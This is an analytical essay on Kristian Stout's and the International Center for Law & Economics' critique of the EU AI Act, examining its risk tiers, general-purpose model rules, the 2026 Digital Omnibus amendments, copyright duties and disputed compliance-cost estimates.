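# Kristian Stout's Critique of the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

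## Kristian Stout, his institute and the EU AI Act

Kristian Stout is an American lawyer and the director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that uses economics to study regulation. Since 2023 he and several colleagues have criticised the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. They argue that the Act puts different technologies under one set of rules, that it regulates before anyone has shown harm, that it gives regulators wide discretion over large general-purpose models, and that its costs keep firms out of the European market.

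Stout worked as a web developer, was chief technology officer of SendAFrame.com and lectured in computer science at Rutgers University before he practised law, according to his International Center for Law & Economics profile, *Kristian Stout*. He also writes on telecommunications and competition.

ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. In a footnote to a government filing, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) write that its funding comes from "numerous companies, foundations, and individuals", some whose interests favour ICLE's positions and some whose interests oppose them, and is unrestricted unless a publication states otherwise. The footnote names no donors, so it does not show whether firms that the AI Act regulates help fund ICLE's work on it.

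### The test that ICLE applies

In the same filing, Fruits and colleagues say a rule should correct a demonstrated market failure, use a tool that matches that failure, and bring benefits that exceed its costs. A market failure is a case where ordinary buying and selling gives a bad result, as when a factory's smoke falls on neighbours who have no part in the sale. If buyers cannot see a defect, for instance, a duty to disclose it matches the failure better than a limit on the price.

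New technologies rarely pass the first part, because little evidence of harm exists yet. Fruits and colleagues conclude that governments should apply existing laws, such as those on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and gather evidence before writing rules specific to AI. They call this strategic forbearance. They cite as precedent a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight, which they say barred the aviation regulator from writing safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The regulator still licensed launches, and operators had to warn passengers in writing and remained liable for damage.

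The economic argument for waiting is based on option value. Someone who delays a decision that is hard to reverse can still make it later, with more knowledge. Fruits and colleagues take the idea from a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about preserving the natural environment. The irreversible step in that article was development, so the reasoning favoured caution about building. ICLE instead treats regulation as the step that is hard to reverse. Whether option value favours an early rule therefore depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to undo, which the three-part test does not determine.

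### The documents and who signed them

The critique appears in pieces by several authors over several years. The first is *The AI Act and Regulatory Overaggregation*, a post published in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. It appeared on Truth on the Market, the blog where ICLE's scholars publish shorter pieces, and Stout's *Archives* there list it among his posts. Stout uses "regulatory overaggregation" to mean governing many different technologies together because they are all called AI.

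In March 2024 Mikołaj Barczentewicz, an ICLE colleague who writes on European data law, issued a statement on the Act for the institute. On 19 March, a week after the European Parliament approved the text, Stout published a sole-authored piece on the rules for general-purpose models, *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act* (Stout, 2024). He found the final law "less alarming than what was initially proposed", but still ambiguous enough for regulators to exploit.

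Two filings went to the American government in the autumn of 2025. Fruits, Sperry and Stout signed the one quoted above, which went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October. It is mainly about American federal and state regulation, and it matters to the European debate mostly as a statement of method. The other, *ICLE Comments to the USTR on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers*, went to the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator. USTR (2025) had set a deadline of 30 October. This filing contains the institute's most detailed case against the AI Act, article by article. The text on ICLE's website names no authors, so its claims are ICLE's, although it cites two articles that Stout wrote with Barczentewicz on other European policies.

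Stout's 2026 posts on AI deal mainly with American debates. In the first notable one, *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he repeats his 2023 objection to treating AI as a single thing to govern, but does not mention the AI Act. Later titles in his *Archives* include *Open Models, Closed Minds* and *Tap Your Own Brakes*, which is about whether AI companies that slow down together would violate antitrust law. Of all these documents, only the two blog posts from 2023 and 2024 are both under Stout's name and mainly about the AI Act.

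### What the Act requires

American readers often find the Act strange because they expect something like a privacy statute. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces the Act's structure to European product-safety law, which requires makers of products such as toys and lifts to check them against legal requirements before selling them anywhere in the Union. Most duties therefore fall on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system and places it on the EU market. Lighter duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

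How much a provider must do depends on the use, and the Act sorts uses into four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet.
- **High-risk systems.** These are AI safety components in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I), and stand-alone systems in eight listed areas, among them hiring, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III). A system in a listed area escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It never escapes if it profiles individuals.
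- **Systems with transparency duties.** Under Article 50 a chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and generators of synthetic text, images, sound or video must mark their output in a form that software can detect.
- **Everything else.** Spam filters and most video games fall here, and the tier brings no requirements of its own.

The Act places the most obligations on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A firm selling this software must run a risk-management process throughout the product's life, finding what could go wrong and testing its remedies (Article 9). Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors (Article 10). The firm must write a technical file (Article 11), build in automatic logs (Article 12) and give employers instructions that let them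 interpret the rankings (Article 13). A person must be able to oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14), which must also reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The system then undergoes a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements (Article 43), after which the firm signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database.

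Critics sometimes overstate that last check. *The Strange Kafka World of the EU*, a post on the economics blog Silicon Continent, describes it as a verification with a designated authority that ends in a certificate. That is wrong for the applicant-ranking firm, because Article 43 lets providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own systems. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers may need an independent assessor, but they can avoid this by following official standards in full. AI inside medical devices and similar products goes through the procedure that already governs the product, which often involves an outside assessor. ICLE is more careful and writes that third parties take part "for certain high-risk systems".

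Articles 9 to 15 mostly state aims and give few measurements. They leave details, such as how accurate a hiring tool must be, to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what compliance means.

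### The separate regime for general-purpose models

This scheme assumes that a product has an intended purpose. *The European Union AI Act*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that large language models fit it badly because safety law works when someone can assess the risks of one intended use, and people can use these models for almost unlimited purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and its duties apply to the model itself, whatever anyone builds with it.

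Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

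The Act places additional obligations on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

The dividing line is a number. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that define this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications of computer arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens then needs

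6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria such as the number of its users, and it may change the threshold itself. The threshold is therefore a starting presumption, and Stout worries about the Commission's discretion over models both above and below it.

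### Fines

Article 99 covers AI systems and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Article 101 covers general-purpose models and gives the Commission the power to fine. Under both articles, the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of the firm's worldwide annual turnover, except that under Article 99 small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two.

| Breach | Ceiling |
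|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk and transparency duties (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties on general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

ICLE cites only the top row, and calculates from it that an American company with revenues above $100 billion risks more than $7 billion per violation. That figure is right for a firm that sells a banned system. But ICLE spends most of its pages on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and the ceiling for breaking those is 3%, or about $3 billion for the same firm.

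### The Digital Omnibus and the law in December 2026

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the harmonised standards were not ready by late 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The original proposal made the start date depend on the standards. As the law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or twelve months after for AI inside regulated products, with a final date in each case. The adopted text drops this condition and keeps only the final dates. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade association, lists them in *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*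 as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The Council gave its final approval to the amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

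Other parts of the package tighten the law or shift responsibility. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. Providers got little extra time to mark synthetic content. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026, and newer systems had to comply at once. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the risk-based approach remains and that the main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers. The extra time for firms does not resolve Stout's objection to the categories themselves.

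The delay also limits how far anyone can test the critique, because no provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties. Every figure for their cost, whether from ICLE or its opponents, is therefore a forecast.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. For the first year, providers of these models had duties but the Commission could not fine them. Under the Act's timetable, its power to do so began on 2 August 2026, and none of the extensions described above changes that date. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access, require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines under Article 101. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

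## Objections to the risk categories and the general-purpose model rules

### One law for many technologies

Stout's oldest objection is that the Act treats AI as a single thing. In his 2023 Truth on the Market post on overaggregation, he writes that "AI" is a label for various software tools that use different methods for different ends, so a common framework is likely to fit them badly. He adds that ChatGPT upset the draft's assumptions while legislators were still working on it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, likewise write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

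His institute, ICLE, made the argument at greater length in a June 2023 filing to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was asking how to hold AI systems accountable. The filing compares privacy with intellectual property. People use the word "privacy" for both the publication of intimate pictures without consent and the sale of a phone's location to bounty hunters. The pictures cause distress and ruin reputations, while the location data exposes a person to stalking, so a general privacy law may suit neither case. Intellectual property has no such general law. Copyright and patents have their own statutes and remedies, although courts borrow ideas between them. ICLE wants AI law to develop the same way, with legislators starting from a particular harm, asking whether existing law covers it, and writing new rules only for what remains.

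In one of its examples, ICLE argues that if a legislature bans predictive policing as an AI practice, police might get most of the same results from public records and a spreadsheet. It asks whether the wrong lies in the AI or in the practice. Article 5 of the final Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it does not cover an officer who works out similar scores by hand.

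*Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (Barczentewicz and Stout, 2024) raises the opposite concern, that the Act defines AI too broadly. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate predictions, content or decisions. Barczentewicz and Stout fear that this includes expert systems and decision trees, which programmers have used since the 1960s. The Act's preamble excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but programmers now use AI tools to write code, so even ordinary programs could arguably fall outside the exclusion. They hoped that Commission guidelines would clear this up, but the guidelines published in February 2025 did so only in part. These exclude basic data processing and the classical search methods of older chess programs, but still cover early expert systems for medical diagnosis.

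*The EU AI Act*, a defence of the law on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a system's duties depend mostly on its intended use. The definition of AI therefore matters less than ICLE suggested in 2023, when it warned that the draft could burden businesses that use spam filters and office software. A spam filter may well count as an AI system under the final text, but its maker has no high-risk duties. An image-recognition method can fall under Articles 9 to 15 when it helps a medical device diagnose tumours, but not when it sorts holiday photographs.

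In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2025), a filing to the American government that he alone signed, Stout repeats that the AI Act does not adequately account for how varied AI is. He prefers rules that respond to observed harms, but he allows that a "proportionate, risk-based framework" could also work if its requirements followed actual risk and context. He would reserve the closest scrutiny for fields such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The Act's high-risk lists cover many of the same fields, so the dispute over AI systems is largely about whether the EU's categories follow actual risk.

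### Whether the tiers follow risk

The legal scholar Martin Ebers concludes that important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He favours risk-based regulation, so his criticism does not depend on ICLE's preference for existing law.

Ebers mainly objects that the Act considers harms without weighing them against benefits. Under the EU's older rules on medical devices, a manufacturer can justify a risk by showing that the benefit to patients outweighs it. Ebers finds no clear equivalent in the AI Act, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer could defend a diagnostic model that is hard to interpret but more accurate than the alternatives. He also finds little evidence behind the lists of dangerous uses. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added more uses with little or no justification.

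Such categories can include low-risk systems and miss risky ones. A program that only finds duplicate records may fall under Annex III because of the field it works in, and its provider must then document why the exemption applies. A health app that does not legally count as a medical device may fall outside the high-risk category even if it poses real risks to patients. Ebers also objects that predictable, rule-based software in a listed area faces the same requirements as machine learning, although legislators wrote most of those requirements for machine learning.

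Some of these objections are overstated. Ebers counts self-driving cars and military robots among the dangerous uses that the Act leaves out, but the EU regulates vehicles under separate safety laws, and defence is largely a matter for member states. Several requirements also vary with the system. Article 10's rules on training data apply only where developers train a model on data, and Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risk and autonomy.

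Ebers thinks the faults can be fixed because the Commission can issue guidelines, amend Annex III and approve standards that take account of benefits and evidence. His analysis supports Stout's complaint that the categories fit badly, but he argues for repairing them, whereas ICLE would have preferred to start from existing law.

Stout puts the objection in a more practical form in his May 2026 post on the "very large hammer", a reply to Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who opposes broad advance regulation but takes cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. Stout accepts that AI is risky and asks "where the risk attaches". He argues that AI is a system of layers, and that in most of the feared scenarios the danger comes from a particular capability and the conditions of access to it, not from the mere existence of a model. He suggests that providers watch for abnormal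 patterns of use and perhaps check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do. He is sceptical of a rival proposal for licensed private verifiers, partly because the firms being assessed would pay them, as happened with credit-rating agencies.

Annex III attaches duties to uses such as ranking job applicants, which is close to where the harm would occur. Stout's objection is much stronger against the systemic-risk rules, which apply to a model because of the computing power used to train it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, also doubts that training compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating risk. Stout's alternative of restricting access to dangerous capabilities requires knowing which models have them, but he does not explain who would find out. The evaluations that Article 55 requires are one way to find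 out.

### Regulating before harm appears

ICLE rejects the precautionary approach outright. Its 2023 filing cites a study of Japan after the Fukushima accident. According to the study, giving up nuclear power reduced energy use and so increased deaths. Stout took a similar position on American policy in a statement that ICLE (2025) released with its October filing: "Only after we gather that empirical evidence can we craft precise, targeted rules." A law-and-economics post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) makes the related criticism that the EU's Act sorts AI by risk without regard to whether the market has failed.

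The economic case for strategic forbearance is that waiting has option value. How much it has depends on what happens in the meantime, which a made-up example can show. Suppose a rule costs 10. There is a 25% chance that a technology is dangerous and will do harm of 60 unless the rule is in place, and a 75% chance that it is harmless. Compared with never regulating, adopting the rule now is worth

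0.25 × 60 − 10 = 5.

If the government waits, it learns which case it is in and pays for the rule only if the technology is dangerous. But in that case some harm, h, has already occurred. Waiting is then worth

0.25 × (60 − 10 − h) = 0.25 × (50 − h).

With no early harm, this comes to 12.5, which is far better than acting now. Waiting is still better as long as h is below 30. It loses its advantage once half the total harm arrives before the government can respond.

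The main reply to ICLE is that forbearance suits harms that start small, are noticed quickly and can be stopped by a later rule. It suits sudden or irreversible harms badly, because most of the damage happens before anyone can learn from it. Market pressure may not limit the damage either. In an article on rare, severe AI failures, Kolt (2024) argues that developers have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harms spread across society.

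The example also assumes that the full cost of 10 is lost as soon as the rule is adopted. Suppose instead that the government can repeal the rule if the technology turns out to be harmless, and that firms have spent only c by then. Acting now is then worth 12.5 − 0.75c, which beats waiting whenever h is greater than 3c. The threshold for h is 30 when c is 10, as before, but it drops to 6 when c is 2, so even modest early harm justifies an early rule.

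Fruits and colleagues have reasons to expect a high c. They cite work by Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, on telecommunications rules that delayed digital networks and mobile phones, and they argue that early regulation prevents the market experiments that would have shown which rules were needed. Yet they also recommend that every new AI rule include an expiry date or a compulsory review, which would lower c and so weaken the case for waiting. The EU's own experience is mixed. It postponed the high-risk duties before they applied, so the law can be changed, but firms that had already prepared for the old deadline could not recover what they had spent.

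The 2004 spaceflight law, which ICLE cites as a precedent, has a good safety record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, no commercial human spaceflight had killed a passenger or a member of the public as of May 2025, although a 2014 test flight killed a crew member. Fruits and colleagues credit the law with helping to build the industry and say the regulator now has enough flight data to write good standards.

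However, they are wrong that the law set the ban on new safety rules to run until 2023. It set a period of eight years, which Congress has extended several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The pause was meant to end in 2012 and will have lasted 23 years, so a decision to hold off on regulating can outlive its purpose just as regulations can.

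The comparison with AI is also loose, because space passengers accept the risk in writing, while people assessed by hiring or credit software usually have not. They are more like the people living under the flight path, for whom the 2004 law kept safety rules in place.

### Systemic risk and the Hand formula

Stout discusses the rules for general-purpose models in his March 2024 post. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other firms build on the models.

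In finance "systemic risk" means the danger that one failure sets off others. Stout thinks the Act's concept is closer to the Hand formula, a test for negligence from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss, a party that omits the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

According to Stout, both tests consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and both can cover a risk that is tiny in each case but large in total. He concedes that courts apply the formula to one party's conduct in one situation, while the Act classifies whole groups of models and requires providers to look for risks and reduce them in advance.

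The comparison is even weaker than these concessions suggest. Article 3(65) does not include B, so the cost of precautions does not affect which models belong to the class. Nobody has to estimate P or L either. Article 51 relies on training compute, and the criteria for designating other models include their size, benchmark results and number of users.

Suppose a precaution would cost €2 million and remove a 0.1% chance of a €1 billion loss. The expected loss is €1 million, less than the precaution costs, so a provider that omits the precaution is not negligent under Hand's formula. The duties in Article 55 still apply if the provider's model is above the compute threshold, but they do not necessarily require this precaution. Under Article 56, risk measures in codes of practice must be proportionate and take severity and probability into account. Something like Hand's balancing therefore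 affects how much a provider must do once the duties apply.

One argument for imposing the duties before any harm occurs is that a provider seldom knows P in advance. If the true chance in the example were 0.3%, the expected loss would be €3 million and the omission would be negligent. Testing the model is one way to find that out. Liability after the event also deters less when victims cannot trace their loss to a model, or when the firm cannot cover the loss, as when a company worth €100 million causes €1 billion in damage.

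Stout claims that the Act creates a "presumption of risk merely wherever a large-scale GPAI [general-purpose AI] is operating." He is broadly right about models above the threshold, which are classified without any finding that harm is likely. But the Act makes no such presumption about large models below the threshold, and a provider above it can contest the classification under Article 52, though it bears the burden of proof. Article 55 also lets the provider keep selling the model while it tests and reports. The better objection is to the level of the threshold. Ebers writes that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

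### Mistral, Anthropic and the Code of Practice

Stout feared that the systemic-risk category would become "a significant lever" for regulators to intervene in how firms such as Mistral and Anthropic develop and release their products. He was thinking of Europe's experience with its data protection law. He wrote that the EU should ideally not block AI without evidence of tangible harm.

The Act's text gives Stout some grounds for concern. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or withdraw a model under the same article, but the only stated condition is that the step be "necessary and appropriate", and no separate clause requires proof of harm.

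The EU began with a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model, and another chapter covers copyright. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a framework that sets out which levels of risk they will accept, and to test their models against it. They must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it and report serious incidents afterwards.

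Both firms that Stout named signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, an objection close to Stout's worry about how regulators would fill in a vague law. The firms that signed may still find the rules burdensome, because a provider that refuses has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. The four dangers in the Code are mostly specific capabilities, so the Code is closer than the compute threshold to what Stout asked for in 2026.

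Stout's fear is still largely untested because the Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months. Gstrein and colleagues have the opposite concern, that success depends on effective enforcement.

### Copyright

Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy, under which they must, in particular, detect and respect opt-outs. EU law already lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated search for patterns) unless the rightsholder has opted out. Stout relies on Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex, who reads the Act as confirming that this exception covers AI training. Article 53 also requires a training summary, which may lead to lawsuits because, as Guadamuz notes, rightsholders have tended to sue developers who disclosed their training data.

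Stout worries that these duties will freeze relations between rightsholders and developers. He wants the two sides to bargain and create a new market. He thinks Congress could adjust American law step by step, while the EU's more rigid provisions might stop such a market from developing. This contrast is doubtful, because the EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force. An opt-out can also start a negotiation, since a publisher that withholds its archive can then sell access to it.

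Stout makes a better argument in his 2025 filing. Large models train on billions of works, and almost any single work adds so little that negotiating a licence would cost more than the licence itself. If so, an opt-out helps the owner of a large archive far more than an individual novelist, who can withhold a book but is unlikely to find anyone willing to license it. Stout would rather tie compensation to what models produce.

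He does not think American law lets developers copy without limit either. AI companies' main defence in American courts is fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. In 2024 he doubted that it was as clear-cut as they seemed to believe, and a year later he still described its application to training as open to "substantial dispute".

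## Compliance costs, market entry and European competitiveness

ICLE sets out its economic argument most fully in its unsigned 2025 trade filing. It points out that a provider of a high-risk system has to set up risk management, data governance and documentation before selling anything in Europe, and that much of this costs the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. A large firm can spread the cost over many sales, but for a small one it may exceed all likely earnings in the EU. ICLE expects such firms to stay out of the EU market, which protects those already in it from competition.

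Suppose compliance costs €400,000 in a product's first year, and firms keep 40% of their revenue after all other costs. A firm needs European sales of €1 million to break even. A small firm that expects sales of €600,000 would keep €240,000, pay €400,000 and lose €160,000, so it would not enter the market. A large firm with sales of €100 million would keep €40 million before compliance costs and spend 0.4% of its revenue on compliance.

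ICLE adds that the Act shields established European firms from American challengers. The compliance-cost argument does not support this claim, because compliance costs favour large firms wherever they are based, and the largest technology firms are American. Respondents to Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which ICLE cites for another figure, expected the main winners to be big American technology companies and AI start-ups outside the EU.

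The Act gives small firms some relief, including simpler documentation, lower fees and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under a regulator's supervision. ICLE doubts that this will offset the cost of compliance. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), also finds it unclear how much start-ups will save.

### Where the €400,000 comes from

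ICLE writes that a small firm may pay up to €400,000 per high-risk system. It takes the figure from a July 2021 report by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft Act. In the report's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller applies the figure to a typical small or medium-sized firm. The report assessed the Commission's first proposal, three years before the final text.

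Mueller took his raw numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies for the Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to his use of them. It had estimated that a firm without a quality management system, the written procedures for controlling design, testing and record-keeping, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and another €71,400 a year on upkeep. CEPS suspects that Mueller added one year's upkeep to the top of the range, which gives €401,400.

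A firm that already has a quality management system avoids most of this expense, and a firm that builds one for its first product can reuse it for a second. ICLE's phrase "per high-risk AI system" therefore overstates the cost for a firm with several products. Mueller defended the figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), arguing that quality management systems do cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have one. That may be true of medical-device makers, but a French start-up told Liebl and Klein that it could not estimate its costs, because it had four people and nobody responsible for quality.

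Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about what to count as a cost of the law. The Commission said that firms already make their products accurate and robust to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if that were true, the law would be unnecessary. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both points can hold if most firms take the precautions anyway and the law changes the behaviour of the rest. In that case, the law's extra cost falls mainly on firms that had been doing less.

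Separating set-up from upkeep costs changes the result of the earlier example. Over five years, the top CEPS figures come to €330,000 for set-up plus 5 × €71,400 for upkeep, or €687,000 in total and €137,400 a year. The small firm keeps €240,000 a year before compliance, so it would now make a profit of about €100,000 a year and enter the market, provided it could raise the money for the first year, which would be difficult for many start-ups.

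Other estimates vary mostly with the method. Intellera (2022) modelled a single small or medium-sized provider and estimated its compliance costs at nearly €4 million, or 17.3% of revenue, by scaling them to the value of the AI market. An alternative method in the same study gave €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, which fell to €229,444 with public support centres. These percentages imply a firm with revenue of about €23 million. For a start-up with revenue of €1 million, €301,200 would be 30% of revenue, so even the lower estimates do not refute ICLE's point about small firms.

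The claim that compliance could take 15 to 20% of small firms' research budgets is less well supported. ICLE cites a May 2025 article by Gideon Abako in AI Policy Bulletin but does not say what size of firm the range applies to. A cost of €300,000 is 15 to 20% of a research budget of €1.5 million to €2 million, so the range is plausible for some firms but cannot be true of small firms in general.

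Newer work has not replaced the 2021 cost estimates. The appliedAI Institute still relies on an estimate, from the research behind the Commission's impact assessment, of €216,000 to €319,000 in first-year compliance costs for a firm with 50 employees and one product.

### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. ICLE writes that "recent surveys of AI developers" put the share at 33 to 50%, and infers a "massive underestimation" of the Act's economic effects.

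ICLE's footnote leads to one survey, by Liebl and Klein, from October and November 2022. The 113 start-ups, in six countries, classified their own main products, and about a third had not studied the Act beforehand. The Act was also still a draft, and more than a year passed before legislators agreed on the final Article 6(3), which exempts systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk.

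The appliedAI Institute's study is based on the final Act. Its researchers collected public descriptions of 628 German AI start-ups, classified their products with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. Of the 559 firms they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. Even if none of the other 69 did, the share would be 22.6%, well above the Commission's range.

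However, the Commission was estimating a share of applications, while the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use. The 628 firms had 2,451 uses, nearly four each. If every high-risk firm had only one high-risk use, about 6% of uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The true share could be much higher, but the study does not show that the Commission's estimate was wrong. The share of firms matters more for ICLE's argument about market entry, because a start-up with even one high-risk product must pay for compliance. On the institute's evidence, that share is about a quarter of German AI start-ups, not a third to a half.

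### From $15.2 million to $500 million

For large firms, ICLE uses CCIA's estimate of $15.2 million a year per provider. CCIA, a technology trade association, published the estimate in *Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Services Regulation* in July 2025, just before the duties on general-purpose models began. ICLE does not explain how CCIA arrived at the figure.

CCIA's compliance totals cover the five largest American technology companies, which the Washington Examiner's *EU regulations impose heavy costs on US companies, study finds* lists as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The AI Act would cost them $15.2 million a year each, or $76 million in total. That is about 3.5% of the $2.2 billion that CCIA (2025) estimates all EU digital rules cost them. Most of the rest comes from two laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act (about $1 billion) and the Digital Services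 Act ($750 million), according to CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025). DIGITALEUROPE, a European trade association, also estimates a lower cost for the AI Act than for other digital rules, with €3.3 billion a year for the Act and €60.2 billion for cybersecurity rules, in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

ICLE turns the annual figure into a lump sum. A cost C that a firm pays every year for ever is worth C/r today at a discount rate r, so

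$15.2 million / 0.10 = $152 million.

ICLE says this could be three times a firm's initial investment in a European AI facility, and that it therefore drives investment elsewhere. The arithmetic is right if the cost continues forever without falling; over ten years it would be worth about $93 million. But the comparison is mistaken, because a provider has these duties when it sells in the EU, wherever it does its research. A company that moved its laboratory from Munich to Texas and kept its European customers would still have to comply, as ICLE itself complains elsewhere in the filing. The cost may discourage a firm from selling in Europe, but it gives the firm little reason to move its research.

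In its largest figure, ICLE's filing estimates the effect on American exports at more than $500 million a year, the top category on the trade negotiator's scale. ICLE says that at least 30 American companies, which it does not name, together pay more than $450 million. This matches 30 × $15.2 million = $456 million. If the $15.2 million average describes the five giants, the calculation assumes that the other 25 companies spend as much as giants like Microsoft. That is unlikely, because ICLE itself ties costs to each regulated system, so a firm with fewer such systems would pay less. If the other 25 paid $3 million each, the total would be $151 million. Compliance spending also does not necessarily reduce exports, since a company can pay $15.2 million and sell as much in Europe as before.

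ICLE reaches a total of more than $500 million by adding "hundreds of millions" in revenue from delayed European launches of AI features by Apple, Google and Meta, a figure for which it cites no source. The companies' explanations mostly concerned other laws. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Meta postponed its assistant the same month after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. In 2023 Google had delayed Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, while the same regulator sought more information about privacy. All three delays began before the AI Act entered into force.

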